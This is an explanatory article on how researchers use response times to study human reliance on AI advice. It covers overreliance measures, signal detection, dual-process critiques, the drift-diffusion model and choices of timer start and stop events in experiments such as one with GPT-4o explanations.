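# AI explanations and human response times: what slow and fast decisions show about reliance

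## Why researchers time decisions made with AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model classifies a case, and a person sees its answer before making the final choice. Researchers have studied this with dermatologists judging skin lesions, and with members of the public judging deepfake videos, hotel reviews and the chance that an offender will be arrested again. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes systems, in the expectation that a person will catch the model's mistakes.

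It is hard to tell from people's answers alone whether they catch the AI's mistakes. Someone who agrees with the model after checking every figure gives the same answer as someone who agrees without reading anything. Most of these experiments run on a computer, which can easily log when each click happens, so researchers often also look at response time, the measured interval from a stated starting event, such as the appearance of the AI's prediction, to the person's answer. They especially want to know what happens to response time when the system adds an explanation, meaning anything that appears with a prediction to say why the model made it.

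### One trial

For an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain income.

In the school version, each trial opens with a table of twelve facts about one student. One record describes a 17-year-old whose parents both finished high school, who studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class, wants to go to university and has missed school twice. The participant also sees a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, that the student will pass. An explanation then appears word by word. The neutral version is about 190 words long and covers the clean academic record,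 the study hours, the good health and the low number of absences. The researchers also asked GPT-4o for a version in the style of propaganda and logical fallacies, which calls the student "destined to pass".

At the pace the researchers set, 190 words take roughly 12 seconds to appear. After the last word, Pass and Fail buttons appear and a timer runs until the participant clicks one. The participant then rates their confidence from 1 to 7 and learns whether the choice was right. Everyone completed 6 practice trials and 20 scored ones. A comparison group saw the prediction without an explanation, and their timer started when the prediction appeared.

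GPT-4o was right on roughly two-thirds of the student records, so a participant who always followed its advice would have been wrong about a third of the time. This is why it matters how people decide when to follow it.

### Reliance and discernment

Reliance means giving the AI's answer as one's own final answer. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinctions in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and use "appropriate reliance" for both accepting a correct prediction and correcting a wrong one.

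Suppose a group of people makes 100 two-way decisions with an AI that is right in 80 of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (80 decisions) | 68 | 12 (underreliance) |
| AI is wrong (20 decisions) | 7 (overreliance) | 13 |

This group follows the AI in 75 of 100 decisions, so its overall reliance is 75%. It follows correct advice 85% of the time and incorrect advice 35% of the time. The group's discernment is the difference between those two rates, 50 percentage points.

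Another group might also follow the AI in 75 decisions, but in 60 of the 80 where the AI is right and 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. This group follows the AI 75% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, so its discernment is zero. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right one, so the discerning group gets 81 decisions right and the undiscerning group gets 65. A study that reported only overall reliance would show no difference between them.

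Psychologists have a standard tool for pulling these two things apart. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of event apart from their general readiness to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. Let H be the rate at which people follow correct advice, F the rate at which they follow incorrect advice, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

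d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination between right and wrong advice. A negative c means a general tendency to accept advice, and a positive c means a tendency to reject it. In the example, the discerning group has a d′ of about 1.42 and a c of about −0.33, while the undiscerning group has a d′ of zero and a c of about −0.67.

In real data, discernment tends to be modest. Berger and colleagues pooled 10 datasets and looked at the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was correct and 20% of cases where it was incorrect, a gap of 14 points. Most of the time, they kept their first answer.

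Studies define overreliance differently, which affects how many cases they count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no settled set of measures. Under what the review calls the traditional view, a person overrelies if they choose a wrong answer, see the AI give the same wrong answer and stay with it. Under a newer view, that case doesn't count because the advice didn't change the answer. If people in 4 of the 7 overreliance cases in the table had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the advice, only 3 cases would remain under the newer view. The review's own formula for overreliance divides the number of correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones by the number of decisions in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

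There is also no agreed rate at which people should accept advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, lists several tests for excessive reliance, including whether people accept advice more often than the system is accurate and whether they accept incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones. Neither test would flag the undiscerning group, which accepts 75% of the advice from an AI that is 80% accurate and accepts wrong and right advice equally often. Anyone judging a study should therefore look for separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

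### Kinds of explanation, and when the advice arrives

The most common explanations in this research are feature-based, meaning they show which facts about the case pushed the prediction one way or the other. Half of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. They presented the importance of each fact as red and green highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as a longer text. For images, a heat map can mark the regions that mattered most. Example-based explanations, which appear in six of the reviewed experiments, instead show similar cases for comparison.

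Narrative explanations give the reasons in connected prose, now usually written by a language model. A persuasive explanation is worded to convince the reader, whether or not the prediction is right. A feature chart normally comes from analyzing the model after it has made its prediction. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, however, GPT-4o gave its answer and its reasons in the same reply, and changing the last instruction in the prompt was enough to make the reasons more forceful. Forceful wording therefore doesn't indicate whether the prediction is correct.

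Studies also differ in when people see the AI's advice. In a one-step workflow, the person sees the case and the advice together, as in the trial described above. In a two-step workflow, the person answers first, then sees the advice and answers again. A switch is a change from the person's first answer to the AI's. Spillner and colleagues timed the two answers separately. The second answer took a median of 5.9 seconds. The mean was higher, at 13.2 seconds, because a few people spent several minutes on some cases.

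Of the 22 reviewed experiments, 20 used two or more steps. A first answer, given before the advice appears, lets researchers separate people who changed their minds because of the AI from people who agreed with it anyway. But asking for a first answer may itself change behaviour. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, who tested the two-step workflow as one of several ways to make people think harder. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Results from a two-step study may therefore not apply to a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start.

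### Time as a cost and time as evidence

Researchers use response times for two purposes, and the same paper may use them for both.

The simpler purpose is to measure how much time an explanation adds. If it adds ten seconds to each case without improving accuracy, a person who handles 100 cases loses nearly 17 minutes for no benefit in accuracy. Marusich and colleagues treat response time partly in this way, and note that in time-sensitive work it can matter as much as accuracy. This use needs no theory about what people are thinking, but time is not a reliable measure of effort, because one can change without the other. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compared tasks that people did with and without an AI assistant. On 15 tasks, people with the assistant reported less effort on a standard workload questionnaire, but completion time differed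 significantly on only 3.

Researchers also time decisions for a more ambitious purpose, to infer how people thought about the advice. They take a fast agreement as a sign that the person accepted the advice unchecked, and a slow response as a sign that they examined it. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers at first took this as a sign that people had not engaged with the task, but later doubted that interpretation. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on how the importance of a decision affects reliance, refers to longer decision times as longer deliberation and relates them statistically to whether people followed or rejected the advice.

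Researchers time decisions made with AI advice because timing appears to measure how people engage, without extra work. Raees and Papangelis argue that the obvious alternative, asking people how much they trust the AI, does not show whether they relied on the right advice. They also criticize studies for introducing methods to make people deliberate and then barely measuring how people engage with those methods.

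Researchers time these decisions partly because of research on automation, much of it older than current AI. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes complacency as what happens when a person responsible for monitoring an automated system checks it too seldom and performance suffers. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of experiments that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. In later work on medical software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports that people who verify more, for instance by looking up a drug reference, act on wrong advice less often, although some open the right information and still miss the error. Because checking takes time, a very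 short response suggests that the person did not check.

This idea is easy to misapply to AI advice, because "complacency" can go with opposite predictions about speed. Automation researchers have often measured complacency as a failure to notice a fault or an unacceptably slow response to one, timed from the fault to the moment the operator catches it. Trials with AI advice usually measure the time from the advice to the answer, so there a fast response suggests complacency.

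The other source is dual-process theory, a family of psychological ideas that Vasconcelos and colleagues trace to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, effortful and analytical. System 1 relies on shortcuts, which are efficient but prone to certain errors. With AI advice, a shortcut might be to assume that a prediction is sound because it comes with reasons, while System 2 would compare those reasons with the case. "Cognitive forcing" measures, such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation, are based on this distinction. The theory is less tidy than its use in experiments suggests, since the two systems interact and many judgments mix them. Vasconcelos and colleagues also argue that overreliance can be a strategic choice. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as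 doing the task alone, they argue, people may decide that checking isn't worth it. Inferring a mental process from a response time is also a reverse inference, which is open to the objection that people can be slow for reasons other than careful thought.

### What one response time contains

Some of those reasons are visible in the trial itself. A participant with the 17-year-old's record in front of them may do all of the following before answering:

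- read the case, which means twelve entries in a table;
- read the explanation, whether that is 190 words of prose or a glance at some coloured bars;
- compare the two, for example by checking that the table really lists two absences, or asking whether five to ten hours of study a week deserves to be called dedication;
- resolve a conflict, if the participant expected the student to fail and the AI predicts a pass;
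- move the pointer and click.

Researchers who use time as evidence about thinking are mainly interested in how people compare the AI's advice with their own judgment and deal with any conflict between the two. But the timer records only the total, which includes non-decision time, the time spent reading, perceiving and clicking. A slow reader who spends almost all of 14 seconds reading and then accepts the advice without weighing it would have the same response time as someone who reads everything in 4 seconds and weighs the advice for 10.

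The workflow determines which of these activities the measured time includes. In a one-step workflow, it can include all five. In a two-step workflow, people do most of their reading of the case before the first answer, and the time for the second answer covers the explanation, the comparison, any conflict and any rereading. The measured time also depends on which event starts the timer. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants could read the explanation while its words were still appearing, so they had done some of their reading before the timer started.

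An explanation can also lengthen one activity and shorten another. If a participant takes eight seconds to read a paragraph of reasons but then spends eight fewer seconds searching the table, the total response time stays the same.

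## What a fast or slow response can mean

A fast answer doesn't show that a participant accepted advice without checking it, because people who do check can also be quick. Researchers who treat fast answers as unthinking are usually making a reverse inference. They start from the premise that people who accept advice without checking it answer quickly, which may be true, and conclude that a participant who accepted advice quickly didn't check it.

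People who accept an AI's prediction quickly may still have checked it. Suppose 100 people accept a prediction, 30 without checking and 70 after checking, and that 27 of the 30 and 28 of the 70 answer within five seconds. Unchecked acceptance is then nearly always fast, yet 28 of the 55 fast acceptances, just over half, come from people who checked. To infer from a fast response that someone didn't check, a researcher would need to know how common checking is and how often people who check answer quickly, which response times alone don't show.

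Cappelen and colleagues ran an experiment with the dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and someone else. Fair decisions took 38.4 seconds on average and selfish ones 48.5, and they concluded that fairness is intuitive. In *Fairness is intuitive*, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) objected that both averages are long. A few seconds may be enough for conscious reflection and 30 seconds is ample, so both groups could have deliberated, with the selfish group taking about ten seconds longer. Some people's first impulse may even have been selfish, with reflection turning them towards fairness and further reflection turning them back.

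On this view, speed is evidence of intuition only if the response is so fast that deliberation is unlikely, and Myrseth and Wollbrant accept that this limit is hard to set. Spillner and colleagues found that people often spent less than five seconds on an AI's explanation, but five seconds is a doubtful limit because it is long enough to look at a bar chart and compare it with an existing opinion.

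They also object that a quick decision can follow from earlier thought. The times in the generosity experiment included reading the instructions, and understanding instructions takes some deliberation. Similarly, in the school experiment by Marusich and colleagues, a participant who clicks Pass one second after the timer starts may have weighed the case while the explanation was appearing.

### Easy choices are fast choices

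People also decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option, and slowly when two options seem about equally good. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed how this can produce a speed difference that looks like a difference between intuition and deliberation. In their example, two experimenters time choices between ales and bourbons. One stocks excellent ales and poor bourbons, so most participants strongly prefer the ale and choose it fast. The other stocks the reverse and finds fast bourbon choices. The first could conclude that people intuitively favour ale, and the second that they intuitively favour bourbon, although the results differ only because the experimenters stocked different drinks.

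They then looked for the same effect in real data. In a dictator game, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish split of money and a more generous one. Selfish choices took 2.82 seconds, compared with 3.10 for generous ones. But participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, which suggests that it was the easier choice in most trials. The more often someone chose selfishly, the longer their generous choices took relative to their selfish ones. For people who chose each option about half the time, the two kinds of choice took about the same time.

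To control for strength of preference, the researchers fitted a standard model of social preferences to each person's choices. The model assigns each split of money a value for that person, and the difference in value between the two options measures how strongly the person prefers one. When the analysis included this difference, the difference strongly predicted response time, and whether the choice was selfish or generous no longer did (p = 0.38).

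Krajbich and colleagues used a second dataset to create a speed difference where there had been none. In it, 41 people made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. The options were well balanced. People took the immediate money 53% of the time, and the two kinds of choice took about equally long, at 1.17 and 1.23 seconds. They then kept only the 140 trials in which the immediate $25 should look attractive to a typical person. In this subset, immediate choices were significantly faster, at 1.15 seconds against 1.26, and a researcher who saw only these trials might have concluded that impatience is intuitive. Controlling for strength of preference removed the difference.

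For their last test, Krajbich and colleagues ran a new experiment based on a study by Rand, Greene and Nowak. Rand, Greene and Nowak had found that people who decided faster gave more to a common pot, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive. In the original version, each member of a group of four receives 40 units of money and decides how many to contribute, and every unit contributed pays 0.5 units to each of the four members. In the new experiment, 175 people played that version and two others, one in which contributing paid less and one in which it paid more.

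| Paid to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of participants | Slower half of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The people who decided quickly were the selfish ones when giving was expensive and the generous ones when it was cheap. The same participants made all three decisions, so a fixed intuitive tendency towards generosity cannot explain the pattern. The difference in the first row is large, but the one in the middle row could be chance (p = 0.12) and the one in the last row is only just significant (p = 0.03). Failing to detect a difference among 25 dictator-game players also doesn't prove that none exists. Krajbich and colleagues say that people may still lean towards generosity, but they object to inferring this from response times.

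The same argument applies when the two options are accepting and rejecting an AI's answer. The 17-year-old in the school experiment has a clean record, and most people would probably predict a pass without any advice, so they can quickly accept that prediction from the AI. A study with mostly easy cases like this would tend to find fast acceptances and slow rejections, while one with mostly implausible AI predictions would tend to find the reverse, even if participants were equally careful in both. Comparing the two times therefore requires a measure of how easy each case was, such as how often people working without an AI agree on the answer.

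### Slowness as a sign of conflict

In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on that paper, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) accepted the criticism but argued that it applies less widely than it seems to. Psychologists who study the two kinds of thinking already use the term "labelling fallacy" for the mistake of calling one answer intuitive and the other deliberate. Many dual-process theories don't use such labels, since quick thinking can reach a correct answer and slow thinking can defend a biased one.

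Another proposed use for response times is based on conflict between possible answers. In a typical experiment, participants learn that there is a 99.5% chance that Paul is a nurse, and then read a description that makes him sound like a doctor. Most people go with the description. De Neys and Glumicic found that they took roughly five seconds longer to do so when the description contradicted the numbers than when the two agreed. People slowed down when the two conflicted, whichever answer they gave.

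This comparison avoids the labelling fallacy because it is between two kinds of problem, and the experimenter decides which problem each participant sees. Pennycook and colleagues explain the result with a three-stage model in which initial answers come to mind, the person may or may not notice that the answers conflict, and noticing the conflict triggers effortful reasoning.

A single-process theory can also explain the extra time, since conflicting information makes the options harder to tell apart. Pennycook and colleagues therefore point to a finding that they think fits their account better. When the numbers are less lopsided, say 700 lawyers and 300 engineers instead of 995 and 5, the extra time for stereotypical answers shrinks, but the time for answers that follow the numbers does not change. They argue that people who follow the numbers must override the same stereotype in both versions,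 whereas some who follow the stereotype never notice a conflict, and more of them miss it when the numbers are moderate. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes largely from their own earlier experiments, and they grant that a single-process model could explain at least part of it.

With AI advice, the conflict would usually be between the participant's own view and the AI's prediction. Someone who expects a student to fail may slow down when the AI predicts a pass, and may then accept or reject the prediction. A slow acceptance could mean that the person scrutinized the advice well, or that they struggled and gave in to bad advice. Researchers can learn more from a fast acceptance if the person gave the opposite answer in the first step of a two-step workflow than if they already agreed with the AI.

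A slow response doesn't always mean conflict, either. In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) studied written puzzles that take people around half a minute or longer. Some came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers also wrote a version of each puzzle without the conflict, keeping its length within 10% of the original so that reading time would not explain the results.

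They split the average response time into parts:

average time = D + q·T₁ + (1 − q)·T₂

Here D is the time it takes to detect and resolve a conflict, T₁ is the time of the intuitive process, T₂ is the longer time of the deliberate process, and q is the share of answers that come from the intuitive process. As an invented example, T₁ could be 10 seconds and T₂ 30 seconds. If a puzzle has a conflict that takes 2 seconds to resolve and 60% of answers are intuitive, the average time is 2 + 6 + 12 = 20 seconds. If the puzzle changes so that the tempting answer is also the right one, the conflict disappears and perhaps 90% of answers are intuitive, so the average falls to 12 seconds. If the change instead removes the tempting answer, the conflict also disappears, but everybody has to work the answer out and the average rises to 30 seconds.

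The 158 students in the experiment followed this order on the reflection puzzles, answering fastest when their intuition was right and slowest when they had no intuitive answer. Results were mixed on classic probability puzzles, which took them even longer. Similarly, a participant in an AI study who takes half a minute may be struggling with a disagreement, or may have had no first impression and be working through the table from the top.

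### The drift-diffusion model

So far, this section has only listed possible causes of a slow response. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, argue for models that predict the choice and the response time together, because data can then prove a model wrong on either one. In the studies they reviewed, economists rarely used such formal models and mostly interpreted response times using the idea of two systems of thinking.

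The best-known model that predicts both is the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision between two answers as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence. Imagine a participant choosing between Pass and Fail, with the evidence so far as a point on a vertical line. Evidence for Pass moves the point up, and evidence for Fail moves it down. The movement is jerky, because perception and attention fluctuate from moment to moment. When the point reaches a threshold at the top or the bottom, the person gives the matching answer. Four quantities govern the process, and Myers, Interian and Moustafa (2022), in *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, explain each of them without much mathematics:

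- The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the point moves towards one of the thresholds. It is high when the evidence is clear and near zero when the case is ambiguous.
- The threshold separation, a, is the distance between the two thresholds. A cautious person sets them far apart and needs more evidence before answering.
- The starting point is where the evidence stands before the person has considered the case. Midway between the thresholds means no bias towards either answer.
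- Non-decision time, which covers perceiving, reading and clicking, usually lasts 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in simple laboratory tasks.

Response time is the decision time, which ends when the point reaches a threshold, plus the non-decision time. If the starting point is midway and the noise has a standard deviation of one unit over one second, two short formulas give the results for a positive drift towards the correct answer:

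accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) · tanh(av / 2)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When the evidence is strong or the thresholds are far apart, tanh is close to 1 and the decision time is roughly a/2v, the distance from the starting point to a threshold divided by the speed. When the evidence is weak, noise carries the point to a threshold sooner than drift alone would, and the person is more likely to reach the wrong threshold.

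The table starts from a drift rate of 1 and a separation of 2, and then changes one quantity at a time.

| | v | a | Non-decision time | Accuracy | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 2 | 0 s | 0.88 | 0.76 s |
| More caution | 1 | 3 | 0 s | 0.95 | 1.36 s |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 0 s | 0.73 | 0.92 s |
| More reading | 1 | 2 | 0.6 s | 0.88 | 1.36 s |

All three changes make people slower, but only the first makes them more accurate. Extra caution and extra reading produce the same average time, so if an explanation lengthened responses from 0.76 to 1.36 seconds, we could not tell from the times alone whether it had made people more careful or had only given them more to read.

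Accuracy helps to tell the causes apart, but accuracy and average time together are not always enough. Suppose the evidence gets weaker and people become more cautious to compensate, so that v falls to 0.5 and a rises to 4. Accuracy is again 0.88, as in the starting case, but the mean decision time rises to 3.05 seconds. Slower responses with unchanged accuracy can therefore come from something other than reading. The spread of the times also helps to separate the causes. As *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains, non-decision time shifts the whole distribution by a fixed amount. Weak evidence and wide thresholds also spread the times out, mainly by making slow responses much slower.

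Experiments support the separation between caution and evidence. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews studies in which harder stimuli changed the quality of the evidence, while telling people to be fast or accurate changed how much evidence they required before deciding.

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half of the 400 trials, participants believed that an AI was adjusting the task to them, though there was no AI. They answered in 604 milliseconds on average with the supposed AI and 611 without it, and were right 90.1% of the time with it and 89.4% without. According to the fitted model, participants gathered evidence faster when they believed an AI was involved, but were also a little more cautious.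 Faster gathering shortens responses and caution lengthens them, so the two changes partly cancelled out in the average time.

### When the AI's answer has a head start

The starting point is the part of the model closest to what people mean by uncritical acceptance. Suppose the upper threshold now stands for the AI's answer and the lower one for the opposite answer. Someone inclined to agree with the AI starts nearer the upper threshold, so they need less evidence to accept its answer than to reject it, and they accept faster than they reject.

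The formulas above apply only to a midway start. If the starting point is at height s above the lower threshold, the probability of accepting is

(1 − e^(−2vs)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

and the mean decision time for acceptances is

(1/v) · [a·coth(av) − s·coth(sv)]

where coth is 1/tanh. For rejections, a − s replaces s inside the brackets of the second formula. The drift v is positive when the case supports the AI's answer and negative when it contradicts it.

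A person might instead start midway and count the AI's prediction as evidence, which would add to the drift towards its answer throughout the decision. The next table compares the two possibilities. The separation is 2, and the case itself contributes a drift of 1 towards the correct answer. In the second row, the person starts 70% of the way up. In the third, they start midway, and the advice adds 0.5 to the drift towards the AI's answer.

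| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Time to accept wrong advice | Time to reject wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice has no influence | 88% | 12% | 0.76 s | 0.76 s |
| Head start for the AI's answer | 96% | 29% | 0.49 s | 0.96 s |
| Advice counts as evidence | 95% | 27% | 0.92 s | 0.92 s |

The people in the last two rows make almost identical choices. A researcher can distinguish them only by their response times, and only by analyzing cases with right advice separately from cases with wrong advice. If the researcher pooled equal numbers of both, acceptances would also be faster than rejections in the third row, at 0.67 seconds against 0.90, because most acceptances would come from cases where the advice and the evidence agree. A fast average acceptance therefore doesn't establish a head start. The calculation also depends on the simplest version of the model, in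 which right and wrong answers take equally long if the starting point is midway. Real data rarely show this pattern, and fuller versions let the drift and the starting point vary from trial to trial.

A head start can be reasonable, because an AI that is usually right deserves some trust before anyone looks at the case. In this example, a start 70% of the way up is what probability theory implies for an adviser who is right 69% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o's accuracy on the school data. The person in the second row accepts quickly and wrongly accepts 29% of the bad advice, but may still be trusting the AI about as much as its accuracy justifies.

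### Using the model with explanations and AI informants

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) made the drift-diffusion model part of CoXAM, a computer simulation of how people use explanations. They studied two kinds of explanation, weights and rules. A weights explanation gives a number for each attribute of a case. The reader multiplies each number by the attribute's value and adds the results, and the sign of the total gives the prediction. A rules explanation is a small decision tree that the reader follows from one question to the next. The task was to work out what an AI would predict about a wine's quality or a mushroom's type from six attributes.

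For weights, the simulation bases the strength of the evidence on how one-sided the contributions are, dividing the size of their total by the sum of their individual sizes. Contributions of +5, +3 and −2 add up to 6 out of a possible 10, so the strength is 0.6. Contributions of +5, +1 and −4 add up to 2 out of 10, so the strength is 0.2 and the decision is slower and less certain. The formulas for accuracy and time are the same as above, except that the letter a in CoXAM stands for half the distance between the thresholds.

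In CoXAM, this process accounts for only part of the total time. The simulation adds one second for each item a person reads and two seconds for each mental calculation, so someone who reads three values and three weights and multiplies each pair would spend 12 seconds before adding anything up. The simulation picks a strategy by weighing its chance of success against the time it takes. For participants who saw both kinds of explanation in the wine task, it favoured following the rules over making a rough estimate from the weights. The estimate was slightly more accurate, but its predicted time was 11.1 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the rules.

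The researchers fitted CoXAM to the answers of 340 people, and its accuracy across 12 conditions correlated with theirs at 0.91. This is evidence that the simulation can account for what people answer, but it provides little evidence about how long they take, since the researchers say they wanted only a coarse estimate of time for choosing between strategies. The participants were also predicting the AI's output, not deciding whether to follow it, so the results are relevant to how people understand the AI but don't show whether they would rely on it.

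In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) fitted the model to choices between an AI and a human adviser. They gave 102 Colombian university students 30 imaginary situations, some calling for facts and others for personal guidance, and asked which one the students would turn to. Negative drift meant movement towards the AI. The average drift was −1.26 for factual questions and 0.70 for social ones, while the starting point stayed near the middle, at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the students had no general leaning towards either adviser and that their preference depended on the question.

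The paper also suggests that the strong drift towards AI on factual questions may reflect reduced vigilance, meaning that students deferred to AI without enough scrutiny. This is a reverse inference from a model parameter instead of a response time. A high drift rate means that a person finds one option clearly better, so a student with good reasons to ask a chatbot about a fact would also show one. The study also recorded no advice that the students could have scrutinised.

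Its measurements also fit the model loosely. Students answered by moving a slider, and the AI was always on the left. The estimated non-decision time was about 2.4 seconds, several times the usual range that Myers and colleagues give, probably because the students had to read each situation and then position the slider. The study also reports a strong correlation between drift rates and slider positions, averaging 0.74 within each student. The correlation is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the choices used to estimate the drift rates came from the same slider.

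### Decisions that last longer than a second or two

Psychologists developed the model for decisions much faster than most AI-assisted ones. *Modeling response times for two choice decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998) says the model is mainly used for tasks with response times "typically under a second". *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) says that in the standard version, evidence builds up at a constant rate over the second or two that a decision takes. AI-assisted decisions often take 5 to 40 seconds.

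The length matters because what people do in that time may not fit the diffusion model. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists four central assumptions of the model: evidence builds up continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant over time, and the task is fast. A participant in the school experiment reads a table, then reads an explanation, then compares them, which makes at least three stages. The drift may also change direction during the decision. Someone who leans towards Fail because of the two absences may turn towards Pass after reading that the student has never failed a class. In the model, non-decision time is a small and fairly steady remainder, but reading can take up most of an AI-assisted decision and vary with the length of each explanation.

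Some of the model's qualitative predictions probably hold for slower decisions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that people take longer over closely matched options even when decisions last half a minute, and Krajbich and colleagues found the expected reversals in a task where people read the terms of a game and typed in an amount. Researchers can reasonably use the model to work out how caution, weak evidence or a head start would each affect response times and accuracy. Estimating a drift rate from 20-second responses and reporting it as the speed of someone's thinking requires much stronger assumptions.

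Few researchers have checked those assumptions for slow tasks. *Experimental validation of the diffusion model* (2017), which set out to test the model on a slower task, attributes this to repeated advice in the literature to use only fast ones. A tutorial, *Assessing cognitive processes with diffusion model analyses*, recommends first verifying that any new kind of task meets the model's requirements. For AI advice, one check would be to change one factor at a time. Asking people to be more careful should mainly widen the estimated thresholds, harder cases should mainly lower the drift rate, and a longer explanation with the same content should mainly add non-decision time. Arnold, Bröder and Bayen (2014), in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, ran such experiments on memory for previously seen items. Each change mostly affected the intended parameter, but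 the others moved a little, even though recognition memory is one of the model's standard uses.

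## Choosing what to time and what else to record

Two studies of the same task can report very different response times if they start timing at different moments. Suppose one trial of a school experiment runs as follows, with invented times. The student's record appears at 0 seconds and the AI's prediction at 10. The explanation appears word by word from 12 to 24 seconds. The participant clicks Pass at 33 seconds, confirms the choice at 35 and finishes rating their confidence at 39.

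| Clock starts when | Time to the click | Question it answers | Work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| the case appears | 33 s | How long does the whole decision take? | None |
| the prediction appears | 23 s | How long do people take once they have the advice? | Studying the case beforehand |
| the explanation begins | 21 s | How long do people take once they have reasons to read? | Studying the case and reacting to the bare prediction |
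| the explanation is complete | 9 s | How long do people take once everything is on the screen? | All of the above, plus reading and deciding while the text appears |

Researchers who want to know how an explanation affects working time should start the clock when the case appears. An explanation may save people some searching in the case, and a later start could miss that saving. Starting when the prediction appears makes more sense for studying how people respond to advice, although in a one-step workflow that time still includes reading the case. Starting when the explanation is complete excludes the time it takes to display, but it also leaves out any thinking people do while the text appears.

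Researchers also need to start the clock at the same event for every group they compare. That event can't be the start or end of an explanation if one group sees no explanation. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the clock started at the prediction for the group without explanations and after the last word of the explanation for everyone else, so the times cover different work.

### When to stop the clock

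The first click on an answer is usually the closest record of the moment of choice. If people can change their answer before confirming it, the time to confirmation also includes second thoughts. In the example, the participant might have spent the two extra seconds making a routine click on a second button or going back to check the number of absences. Someone who clicks Pass, changes to Fail and then confirms has clearly reconsidered, but a log that keeps only the final answer wouldn't show the change.

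If the timer stops after the confidence rating, the response time includes the time people spend judging how sure they are. Unsure participants may take longer to choose a number, so a longer total could reflect trouble with the rating scale. Estimates of working time should also exclude a rating that exists only for the experiment.

Saving a timestamp for every event takes almost no effort, and it lets other researchers recalculate the results with a different pair of start and end events. A study that reports only "decision time", without naming the two events, is hard to compare with any other.

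### What a two-step workflow gains and changes

In a two-step workflow, people record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice, so the researcher can time their judgment and their response to the advice separately. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this with a one-step workflow. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses and then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output.

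The total time per image was about the same in both groups, averaging 189 seconds in one step and 191 in two. Only the split at the button click shows that the two-step radiologists often spent little time on the image after the AI's output appeared. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers, equal to about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI.

Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to slow people down considerably. The averages did not show this slowdown, but that is weak evidence against it because the groups were small and individual speeds ranged from just over one minute per image to more than six. The radiologists' impressions also differed from the measured times. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the AI had made them faster, the one-step group averaged 4.2 and the two-step group 2.5.

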